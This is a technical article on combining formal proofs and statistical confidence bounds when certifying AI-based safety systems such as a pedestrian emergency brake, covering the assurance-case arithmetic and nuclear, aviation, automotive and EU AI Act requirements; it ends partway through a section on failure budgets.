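# Combining statistical confidence bounds and formal proofs in the safety certification of AI systems

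## The two kinds of evidence and what each can establish

In safety certification, an authority such as a vehicle or aviation regulator decides whether a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers argue for approval in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. The evidence can include formal proofs and confidence bounds, both of which are mathematical. A formal proof shows, usually by machine, that a model of the system satisfies a written property in every case the model covers. A confidence bound is an upper limit on the probability of failure, computed from a sample of the system's behaviour. AI systems tend to need both because they often combine a learned component with conventional software, and people can completely specify only the conventional software's task.

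### The assurance case and the running example

An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. The international standard definition, quoted in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), also requires a case to state its assumptions explicitly.

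A claim as large as "this vehicle is safe" seldom rests directly on evidence. The developer breaks it into smaller and smaller sub-claims until a piece of evidence supports each claim at the bottom. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists the permitted kinds of step, including dividing a claim into parts and calculating or proving a value. According to *The missing link* (2021), the upper steps should be deductive, so that the top claim must be true if its sub-claims are, and generalisation from test results should occur only at the bottom. An assessor then knows to look for the uncertainty there.

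The running example is an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians, with illustrative numbers. A learned camera component estimates the distance to a pedestrian in the car's path, and a conventional controller uses the estimate to decide when to brake. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) wrote a complete safety case for SMIRK, a similar pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. They required the learned component to place a pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position, and the running example uses the same figure. They limited the operating domain, the conditions in which the system may operate, to clear daytime weather on a rural single-lane road with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. Even for this very small domain, the process they followed required 34 separate items of documentation and evidence.

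### What a formal proof establishes

A proof of the relevant kind shows that property S holds for every input in a set X that satisfies assumption A. In symbols, ∀x ∈ X: A(x) ⇒ S(x).

For the brake, suppose the controller applies full braking as soon as the estimated distance falls to

v·t + v²/(2a) + e,

where v is the car's speed, t the longest delay between the last camera frame that did not trigger braking and full braking, a the deceleration, and e the largest error allowed in the estimate. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, the second the distance it needs to stop, and the third a margin for the camera. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 7 m/s² and an error of 50 cm, the controller brakes at an estimated 18.4 metres. The proof is short. As long as the estimate stays above the trigger distance, the true distance exceeds the trigger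 distance minus e, which is just what the delay and the stop require. The claim then reads:

*For every steady speed up to 50 km/h and every pedestrian who stands in the car's path and comes into view beyond the trigger distance: if the estimate stays within 50 cm of the true distance, full braking begins within 0.3 seconds and the deceleration is at least 7 m/s², the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian.*

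The theorem covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, which no test campaign could do. But it is a conditional statement, so it guarantees nothing about what happens when its assumptions are false. If the camera overestimates the distance by three metres, the car may hit the pedestrian even though the theorem is still correct.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool with the same structure, which combines proofs with simulated tests. Its main example is emergency braking for the car ahead. Each component has a contract of the form "A implies G", where A is an assumption and G is a guarantee. Once a proof checker accepts a proof of the contract, the tool assigns the contract probability 1. It doesn't use the distribution of situations or the desired confidence level, because a proof depends on neither.

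Nobody has a comparable theorem for the camera, mainly because a proof needs a written property to prove and perception is difficult to specify. *The missing link* points out that this difficulty is why engineers use machine learning for perception. Computation is also an obstacle, because exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that it is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons.

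### What a confidence bound establishes

A confidence bound is a claim that the failure probability under operational profile D is at most p. The method used to calculate p gives a limit below the true failure probability in at most a fraction α of repetitions of the sampling, so the confidence level is 1 − α.

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations the system meets in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, separate it from the operating domain. The domain settles only whether night driving is allowed; the profile also fixes what share of pedestrian encounters happens at night. The failure probability is then the total weight, under the profile, of all situations in which the system fails:

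P(failure) = Σ D(x), summed over every x that causes a failure.

For the brake, the claim reads:

*In a pedestrian encounter that follows profile D, the probability that the car fails to stop short of the pedestrian is at most 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.*

The simplest way to support such a claim is to test until a fixed number of encounters has passed without a failure. If the true failure probability were p, one encounter would go well with probability 1 − p, and n independent encounters would all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester picks n large enough to bring that probability down to α. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives

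n = ln α / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and α = 0.05, n rounds up to 2,995. A brake that fails more often than once in 1,000 encounters has less than a 5% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a failure. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases n only to 4,603. Lowering the failure limit requires far more testing, because n is roughly 3/p at 95% confidence, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many encounters. Exact bounds also exist for campaigns in which some failures occur.

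That proportion is the method's great weakness. Levy and Perl give the aviation requirement for a function such as flight control as at most 10⁻⁹ failures per working hour. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this would take about three billion failure-free hours. For road vehicles, Kalra and Paddock estimated in *Driving to Safety* that a demonstration would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries.

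The formula also depends on several conditions. The test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) spells out. The encounters must be independent, so 2,995 camera frames of one pedestrian on one crossing count as closer to one encounter than to 2,995. The failure probability must stay constant, so a developer who repairs the software halfway through testing has to start counting again. Finally, a person or instrument must recognise every failure.

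### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability of safety

The confidence level is a property of the method. If a tester repeated the whole campaign many times, with fresh encounters each time, and computed a limit after each, at least 95% of the limits would be at or above the true failure probability. Vin and colleagues use the same definition, under which a procedure is sound at confidence c if at least a fraction c of its runs produce a correct bound. The brake's true failure probability is the same in every repetition, so any particular limit is either right or wrong.

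An invented case shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose 1,000 brake designs are each tested in 2,995 encounters. Twenty are good and fail once in 10,000 encounters. The other 980 fail 1.1 times in 1,000, slightly more often than the target allows. A poor design has a 3.7% chance of a clean record, meaning no failures, so about 36 of them achieve one. A good design has a 74% chance, so about 15 do. The method gives a wrong limit for about 36 of the 1,000 designs, which is within its 5% allowance. But of the 51 designs with a clean record, 36 miss the target. An assessor who took "95% confidence" to mean "95% likely to meet the target" would be badly mistaken about this group. With a good enough mix of designs, more than 95% of those with a clean record would meet the target.

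Calculating the probability that a system meets its target requires an estimate of how plausible it was, before any testing, that the design was good. Bayesian methods take this estimate as an input and produce that probability. As Zhao and colleagues remark, these methods can sometimes give sufficient confidence from limited data, but the result is only as reliable as the statement of prior knowledge.

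### Where each kind of evidence runs out

| | Formal proof (for all x in X, A implies S) | Confidence bound (at most p under D) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare inputs | Covers them as fully as common ones, if they lie in X and A holds | Counts them only by their weight in D; the system can fail on all of them and still meet the limit |
| Inputs outside the sample | Uses no sample; covers every input in X and none beyond it | Covers unseen inputs from D as a group; gives no assurance about any single one |
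| A wrong specification | Stays valid, for the wrong property | Stays valid, for the wrong definition of failure, though testers may notice the harm |
| A changed environment | Still applies if the new situations lie in X and satisfy A | No longer applies once encounters stop following D |
| How often failure happens | Never, where A holds; no information on how often A fails | An upper limit, at the stated confidence |

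The contrast is clearest for rare inputs. Suppose one pedestrian in 5,000 uses a wheelchair and the camera misses every one of them. The resulting failure probability is 0.0002, well below the limit of 1 in 1,000, and a campaign of 2,995 encounters has a 55% chance of including no wheelchair user. The bound would be correct even though the brake would be unacceptable. On the other hand, a bound keeps effort in proportion to risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. The search for a perfect program can lead to removing such faults one by one, which may hardly change the accident rate.

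A wrong specification undermines both kinds of evidence. The property proved for the brake is that the car stops in time, and a controller that brakes permanently satisfies it. Borg and colleagues treated "ghost braking", an emergency stop with no pedestrian there, as a separate hazard because it can be fatal and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Neither the theorem nor the bound above covers this hazard. A test driver would notice ghost braking on the first day, but a proof checker would not detect it because it checks only the specified property.

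Changes in the environment are subtler. If night encounters become more common, the theorem about the controller still holds, but the camera may err more often in the dark, which would make the brake more dangerous. The statistical bound was calculated for the earlier mix of day and night encounters, so it does not apply to the new one. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Lee and colleagues doubt that many AI applications satisfy even the assumption about the system, because a third party may own the underlying model and update it without notice.

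Some researchers conclude that AI safety should be entirely a matter of probabilities. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) favour this "probabilistic" view over a "binary" one, in which engineers establish a definite boundary of safe operation. They argue that the environment is too uncertain for a deterministic guarantee that failures are absent to be feasible in practice. This is persuasive for a complete system on an open road, but much less so for a component like the brake's controller, whose inputs are a few numbers and whose task can be stated in one line.

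### Two ways of joining them

One way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to test how often a proof's assumptions fail. The theorem doesn't establish how often the camera errs by more than 50 cm, but testing can measure this. If every input lies in X, the brake can fail only when at least one assumption fails, so an upper bound on how often that happens is also an upper bound on how often the brake fails. The bound may be loose, because the brake can still stop in time after a poor estimate from the camera. Testers can tighten it by examining what happens when the assumptions fail.

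Vin and colleagues did something close to this. In their example, two of the three distance sensors have manufacturer's guarantees for certain conditions. Both guarantees applied in 35% of the situations. They proved that the distance estimate was accurate in those situations and spent all the simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could say with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% when they tested the system as a whole. This lowered the upper bound on the failure rate from 8.45% to 5.41%, a real improvement but still far from 1 in 1,000. The result also depends on sensor guarantees that they assumed and on a simulator, and they left the question of how much it differs from real roads to future work.

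The other way is to use proof and testing as separate evidence for the same claim. A developer might prove the brake's software correct, run the finished brake through thousands of encounters, and offer both results as evidence that the brake seldom fails. No formula as simple as the one for n can combine these results, because they can share a weakness. If the proof and the test's definition of failure come from the same mistaken requirement, both will be wrong, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

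## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

A developer who combines a formal proof with test results needs an authority to accept the outcome. Before planning the work, the developer needs to know whether the authority sets a numerical failure target, which confidence level it expects, how much credit it gives a formal proof, and how it allows proof and testing to be combined. Nuclear regulators have answered all four questions for conventional software, and the British procedure requires both analysis and testing. Rules for learned components are newer, and some of those for aviation have been circulating as drafts.

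### Two arguments for one reactor system

A nuclear reactor has a protection system that shuts it down when a measurement such as pressure or temperature leaves its safe range. Engineers call each occasion when the system must act a "demand", and they state its target as a probability of failure on demand. For the automatic brake, each pedestrian encounter is a demand.

Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge such systems by a technical guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). Because software is usually too complex for the traditional methods of estimating reliability, ONR asks the operator for two arguments, which it calls legs. The first, "production excellence", must show that the supplier built the system well at every stage. For the second, "independent confidence building", people outside the supplier examine the finished system.

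To show production excellence, the supplier follows accepted standards from the first specification to final commissioning, runs a quality management system and tests every function. People who took no part in the specification or design check the complete system against its specification. More testing follows on site, and ONR gives 12 months as an example of its duration for the most important reactor systems. The operator must address any weakness in the supplier's process with a "compensating activity" aimed at it, such as an extra analysis of the code.

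Independent confidence building normally begins only after the supplier's work and any compensating activities are finished. The independent team checks the product, how the supplier made it and the test programme, using different methods from the supplier's where possible. If the operator has already used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to compensate for poor code review records, the independent team may use static analysis too. ONR expects it to use a suitably different form, for example with another tool, because the same evidence can't count as both a compensating activity and independent confidence building.

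The second leg also checks the first. If the independent team finds many faults, the operator has to correct them, go back through the production process to look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent work to show that the corrected system is sound. This is stricter than the statistical rule that a repair restarts the count of failure-free tests. The faults the team found are evidence about those it missed, and a new test campaign alone would leave out that evidence.

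### Failure limits and the tests that support them

ONR limits the reliability that an operator may claim for a computer-based system. Without the two legs, the operator can claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands. With them, the limit depends on the system's safety class, where class 1 is the most important to safety.

| Safety class | Claim ONR initially accepts | Lowest claim with strong enough evidence | Failure-free tests for the lowest claim at 99% confidence |
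|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 459 |

The last column gives the number of tests each claim would require, calculated as n = ln α / ln(1 − p). For class 1, the result agrees with ONR's own figure of about 46,000. ONR highly recommends statistical testing but does not demand it for every system.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to any single computer-based safety system, and more testing does not automatically lower it. By the formula, 460,515 failure-free tests would support a claim of 1 in 100,000, but ONR would still regard 1 in 10,000 as the best that current techniques can justify. It leaves room for a better claim if software engineering advances. A fixed limit is reasonable if one doubts the formula's conditions more than its arithmetic, because running more tests does not correct for a failure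 to resemble real demands.

ONR also specifies confidence levels. It requires 95% to 99% confidence for claims in the safety case, but accepts best estimates at 50% confidence for the plant's probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how often accidents of each kind would happen. About 7,000 failure-free tests support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 50% confidence, but only about 1 in 1,500 at 99%. A failure probability quoted without its confidence level can therefore be misleading by a factor of more than six.

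The conditions described earlier for the formula also apply here, and ONR warns that it can be hard to build a reliable way of judging each response. Testers must also start every test with the system in the same state and in the configuration the plant will use. The method applies only to systems that act on demand, so it would cover a pedestrian brake but not a lane-keeping system that steers all the time.

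Some reactors need a much lower failure probability than one computer can provide. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the target for the whole protection function was 1 in 10 million, which the designers reached by multiplying 1 in 1,000 for the primary system by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary system. ONR notes that the justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. It "remains an open question despite significant research" whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems fail independently, so that their probabilities may be multiplied. In such cases, ONR usually expects a simple hardware backup. A carmaker that added a second camera system that uses machine learning to control the brakes would face the same objection, since both systems might miss the same pedestrian.

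### The credit a proof earns

ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on deterministic methods, which examine the design and the code instead of counting failures, with statistical tests as support. Formal proof is one of these deterministic methods. ONR describes how engineers can guard against unwanted code in a class 1 system by translating the machine code back into a form that they can compare with the specification, then proving the two equivalent. A proof about the source code alone would miss errors introduced by the compiler.

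For processors and other complex hardware components, ONR accepts either evidence of many years of use without design faults or "rigorous formal proof of the design plus comprehensive type testing", where type testing means tests on samples of the product. The proof can replace the long service record, but the tests are still required. ONR does not quantify this substitution.

The most recent international statement is the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). The task force consists of 11 regulators and technical support bodies from nine countries, including ONR. It uses "shall" for positions that all members agree on and "should" for practices that most of them support. The document is not law, and national regulations may differ from it.

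The members agree that any credit for a formal method depends on the specific evidence it has produced and on what that evidence contributes to the safety demonstration. The developer must document the method's limitations and use other means to cover whatever the formal specification leaves out. There must also be objective evidence that the method has already succeeded in an application with comparable properties. This last condition is difficult to meet for new techniques, such as a recent neural-network verifier, because their first users have no earlier success to cite.

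The task force gives two reasons for this caution. First, no current theory covers all the features of a real system, so each analysis deals with only some of them. Second, a proof compares the system with a reference, such as a model or a desired property, and that reference may not express what nuclear safety requires. This second reason is the wrong-specification problem, illustrated earlier by the permanently braking car, and it explains why these regulators do not reduce the required testing by a fixed amount in return for a proof.

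### A test plan for a real protection system

The French companies EDF and AREVA applied the two-leg procedure to the UK EPR, a reactor design they submitted for assessment in Britain. Their pre-construction safety report, *PCSR* (2012), sets out the planned work for the reactor's protection system, a class 1 system with a target of 1 in 10,000, but contains no test results.

For production excellence, the plan relies on a deliberately simple design. Engineers draw each function as a diagram of ready-made blocks that the supplier has already tested, and a tool generates the program from the diagram. The software runs in a strict cycle that events in the reactor cannot interrupt. Outside bodies assess the underlying platform against nuclear standards.

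The independent work on the protection system includes:

- Static analysis with a tool called MALPAS, which compares what the software does with its specification. The tool also generates proof obligations, which are statements that someone must prove to show that the code meets the specification.
- Validation of the compiler, to check the translation into machine code.
- A review of how much of the code the supplier's tests exercised, with a target of 100%.
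- A campaign of 50,000 statistical tests on the final software release.

EDF and AREVA state that the 50,000 tests will give 99% confidence in the target. If all of them succeed, the formula gives 99.3%. The plan therefore exceeds the minimum of 46,050 tests by a small margin, but it makes no allowance for failures. ONR requires the supplier to correct any failure found in dynamic testing and retest the revised version, so a fault at test 49,000 could invalidate all the earlier tests.

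The 99% comes from the tests alone, even though the analysis addresses weaknesses in the tests, such as inputs too rare to turn up in 50,000 samples. The tests in turn run the compiled program on its hardware, which an analysis of the source code does not. EDF and AREVA planned to have a "sentencing board" review the findings from all the independent work and judge their impact, so the two kinds of evidence would be combined by a committee's judgement.

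The report also describes a proposal to replace part of the analysis with testing for another system, the Safety Automation System, which is in class 2 and has a target of 1 in 100. EDF and AREVA estimated that a full analysis of its software would take "many tens of man years", which they did not consider reasonable for that target. They proposed to review only the key parts and add 500 independent tests based on realistic plant events. By the formula, 500 failure-free tests support 1 in 100 at 99.3% confidence.

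Nuclear regulators make a similar allowance for smart devices, which are sensors and other instruments with built-in software. Their manufacturers often refuse to disclose the source code. For a target of 1 in 100, the task force recommends that an operator who cannot obtain the code document the attempts, show that no suitable alternative device exists and carry out statistical testing. For the stricter target of 1 in 1,000, it calls for rigorous analysis of the source code, which testing cannot replace. Developers who build on another company's AI model without access to its weights are in much the same position as these operators.

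ONR says that strengthening one leg "might lead to a reduction in requirements for the other", but that both must be sound. It does not quantify this trade-off, and it has not settled how to express the second leg as a number. A research report for ONR recommended further guidance on how independent confidence-building measures can support best-estimate figures for software.

### The same rules applied to a learned component

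The task force says that its positions "remain applicable" to artificial intelligence, including machine learning. They are straightforward to apply to the brake's controller, because it is a short program with a precise task, but harder to apply to the camera component.

The members require documents that describe the software requirements correctly and completely, and code that a reviewer can trace to those requirements and check against them. The camera's network has no complete specification, and even if it had one, no individual requirement would correspond to a particular weight. One smaller obstacle is that arithmetic must be fixed-point unless the developer can show that floating-point contributes to safety, and neural networks commonly use floating-point.

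The camera's case would therefore depend mostly on tests, although ONR wants safety cases to rely mainly on deterministic methods. If regulators treated the camera like a sensor whose code is undisclosed, testing might be enough for 1 in 100 but not for the brake's target of 1 in 1,000. This is an inference from the rules for smart devices, since the task force gives no separate figure for learned components.

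The task force advises operators to keep reliability claims for complex systems low and to get the remaining risk reduction from simpler protection systems. In a car, that would mean claiming only modest reliability for the camera, adding a second, simpler means of detecting obstacles, and making a separate argument for each. A proven controller doesn't provide this second protection on its own, because its proof assumes that the distance estimate is accurate.

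A carmaker might also want to use data from cars already on the road. The task force allows credit for operating experience if the functions and inputs are demonstrably the same as in the new application. The records must also match the software version and the conditions of use. Even then, the experience counts only as further testing, not as evidence of good design. Millions of kilometres with last year's camera network would therefore give little direct support to a retrained one, especially if the earlier cars drove mainly on motorways.

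### Aviation

DO-178C is the main document for certifying aircraft software, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. Under DO-178C, engineers link each function to a written requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021), a review of 229 papers, explains why machine learning does not fit this process. Programmers normally write the rules a system follows, but a learned system derives its rules from data, so the specification moves from the code into the data and the training process.

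High test accuracy does not fill this gap. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* points out that certification also requires engineers to establish the model's limits and show that the system stays safe when sensors degrade or rare weather occurs. A low failure probability under the operational profile is therefore insufficient if nobody has examined unusual conditions separately, as the missed wheelchair users in the earlier example show.

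The US Federal Aviation Administration once offered a more flexible alternative called Overarching Properties. A developer would have to show that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system behaves as intended under foreseeable conditions, and that anything beyond the requirements has no unacceptable effect on safety. Both proof and testing could support these claims. But Tambon and colleagues found that the approach was hard to enforce because it lacked a clear checklist, and that it did not seem to have been widely adopted by 2021.

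The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have been working through a joint committee since 2019 on a standard for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) described the committee's concerns about existing standards and what a new one would need. The resulting draft is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from August to mid-September 2025. That August, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while a EUROCAE list of deliverables had given 31 December 2026. An applicant should therefore confirm the standard's status before building a case on it.

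The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, together with means of compliance that it would accept. It published them in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal is a general framework, and EASA plans a second one in 2026 to incorporate it into the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

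EASA has also studied both kinds of evidence with companies. It worked with Daedalean on generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data, and with Collins Aerospace on formal methods for learned components. These research reports can guide applicants, but they do not commit EASA to accepting a particular combination of evidence.

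### General industry and road vehicles

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and other sectors have adapted it. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure probabilities and a set of recommended development techniques. The task force notes that developers have to consider formal methods among these techniques, and that the demands are stricter at higher levels. An informative annex gives a statistical method for relating a failure-free record to these levels.

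A developer who applies every technique recommended for a level has not measured the level's failure probability. The task force says that software quality can be neither quantified nor tailored to demand, and that graded requirements determine how much checking an assessor needs to be adequately confident. A formal proof can therefore help a developer reach a level without showing how often the finished system fails.

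For cars, ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 and covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a broken processor in the brake's controller. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when the brake's camera works as trained but overlooks a wheelchair user. In their 2021 review, Tambon and colleagues judged that the version of ISO 21448 then available addressed the right problem but had no strict criteria for typical weaknesses of machine learning, such as unfamiliar inputs. They found no published standard specifically for certifying machine learning.

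That account is now several years old. ISO and IEC have since published a second part of ISO/IEC 24029, on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI. ISO/PAS 8800 covers road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for autonomous products. Developers should take the requirements from the current editions of these documents, which the 2021 review was too early to assess.

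### The EU AI Act and independent assessors

Unlike the nuclear regulators' table of limits, the AI Act names no general maximum failure probability. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, and then to test the system against them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Providers therefore have to choose a number themselves and defend it.

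In 2026 the EU's Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports. The requirements for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

Meanwhile, companies have begun to sell independent assessments. The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three schemes in October 2026:

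- An assessment of high-risk biometric systems follows the AI Act's own procedure. BSI reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data. The scheme is a pilot, because BSI does not yet have the official designation that it needs to issue the formal certification.
- A performance test for applications built on large language models measures qualities such as correct answers and factual consistency. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's own data and safeguards.
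- A risk-management assessment examines how well a developer identifies and controls the risks of a particular product. It leads to a certificate that refers to two published risk-management frameworks.

The Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited the German company DEKRA for the same three categories of biometric systems, but DEKRA has not announced the official EU designation either. SGS, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland offer different combinations of technical tests, document reviews and help with preparation. Biometric Update stresses that these services are not interchangeable, and that a voluntary certificate does not replace the assessment that the Act requires for some systems.

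A developer can sort these services by the two legs of the nuclear approach. A risk management certificate is evidence of how the developer works, so it belongs under production excellence. An independent performance test of the finished product resembles part of the second leg. To use the test result as a confidence bound, however, the developer needs to know how many cases the assessor tried, how the assessor selected them and how many failed. Without this information, a score of 98% does not establish an upper limit on the failure probability. Neither kind of service provides a formal proof.

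### The four questions answered

The nuclear documents give the clearest answers to the four questions.

| | ONR | Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software | EDF and AREVA's plan for the protection system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure target | Depends on safety class; at best 1 in 10,000 per demand for one computer-based safety system | Applies where the plant's analysis sets one; "extreme caution" below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
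| Confidence level | 95–99% for the safety case; 50% for best estimates | No general level; a worked example uses 99% | 99% |
| Credit for formal proof | Part of the deterministic case; with type testing, can justify complex hardware | Depends on the evidence produced; the method needs a successful precedent | Part of the independent static analysis; no number attached |
| Combining proof and tests | Both legs must be sound; a stronger one may reduce the demands on the other | Operator and regulator agree at the start how each type of evidence will contribute | Both planned; the tests alone supply the confidence figure |

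Neither ONR's guidance nor the task force's positions on formal methods and software reliability give a formula for combining a proof and a failure-free test record into a single failure probability. Both leave experts to judge how to weigh the two kinds of evidence. The task force says developers and regulators still have to determine whether to use qualitative methods, quantitative methods or some combination.

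These answers do not bind authorities outside the nuclear sector. Developers of cars, aircraft systems or medical devices have to check the current rules for their product on the same four questions, and agree with the authority on any combination of proof and testing before testing begins.

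## Setting a failure target and dividing it among claims

If the rules don't set a maximum failure probability, someone has to choose one before anyone can plan the evidence. The number can come from aviation practice, the bands in a general safety standard, or the record of people doing the same job. The developer then has to express it in the right unit, divide it among the sub-claims of the assurance case, and decide which sub-claims to prove and which to measure.

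### Where the numbers come from

The best-known target in safety engineering is one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying aircraft systems, traces it to a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against this total proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

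The figure comes from just two round estimates and an assumed count, although Levy and Perl describe it as the outcome of decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe in service.

The FAA applies the 10⁻⁹ figure only to "statistically controllable" causes of failure and does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Exhaustive testing can't find design errors in complex systems, so for these the guidance relies on a disciplined development process that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. When a neural network overlooks a pedestrian in a camera image, the failure resembles a design error more than a worn-out part, so aviation offers little precedent for testing a neural network against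 10⁻⁹.

Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about 10⁻⁵ for one that causes distress and possibly injuries. The four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 form similar bands, but the standard measures failure in different units for systems that seldom act and systems that act often.

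| Safety integrity level | Needed at most once a year: failures per demand | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A target can also come from human performance. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about one death in 3 million hours of driving. The comparison is fair only if the system and the human drivers face the same conditions. The US average includes drunk drivers, darkness and storms, so a brake that operates only in clear daylight should have to match an alert driver in those conditions.

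Police record collisions between cars and pedestrians, but the number of encounters in which the driver stopped in time is unknown, so nobody can calculate a human failure rate per encounter. Levy and Perl argue that tasks such as collision avoidance have no accident record from which to derive an acceptable rate, a claim that is too strong for pedestrian accidents.

### Converting between units

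For a system that acts on demand,

failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of failure per encounter.

Suppose the car in the running example meets a pedestrian in its path once in 50 hours of driving. With a target of one failure in 1,000 encounters, the brake can fail at most 0.02 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. In the per-demand column of IEC 61508, 1 in 1,000 is at the strict end of level 2. But a car driven 400 hours a year has eight encounters, so the hourly column applies, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ is too high even for level 1. To achieve 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the brake could fail in only one encounter in 20 million.

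A camera network makes a new estimate for every frame, so its developers may report errors per frame. Suppose an encounter lasts 40 frames and the theorem requires an accurate estimate in each. If the probability of an error is q per frame, the probability of at least one error in the encounter is at most 40q, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The true figure is close to 40q if rare errors are scattered among encounters, but only q if errors occur in either every frame of an encounter or none. A developer who doesn't know how the errors cluster has to assume 40q, and can then allow only one error in 40,000 frames if the limit is one in 1,000 encounters. The developer can avoid this problem by counting encounters that contain an error instead of counting frames.

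An hourly failure probability can also depend on how a system is used. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* explains that the FAA's method divides the average probability of failure per flight by the average flight length. A landing failure with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight therefore meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour on five-hour flights but is five times the limit on one-hour flights, even though every landing is equally risky.

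Ghost braking involves no pedestrian, so there are no encounters to count. It needs a target separate from the 1 in 1,000, most naturally an hourly rate.

### The failure budget

A developer can treat the target as a budget and divide it among the conditions in which the system operates. Levy and Perl write the rule as

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | condition i) ≤ δ,

where ωᵢ is the exposure, meaning how often condition i occurs, and δ is the failure target. An illustrative budget for the brake looks like this:

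| Condition | Share of encounters | Permitted failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens, sun high | 80% | 0.0004 | 0.00032 |
| Clean lens, sun low | 15% | 0.002 | 0.00030 |
| Dirty lens | 5% | 0.004 | 0.00020 |
| Reserve | | | 0.00018 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.00100 |

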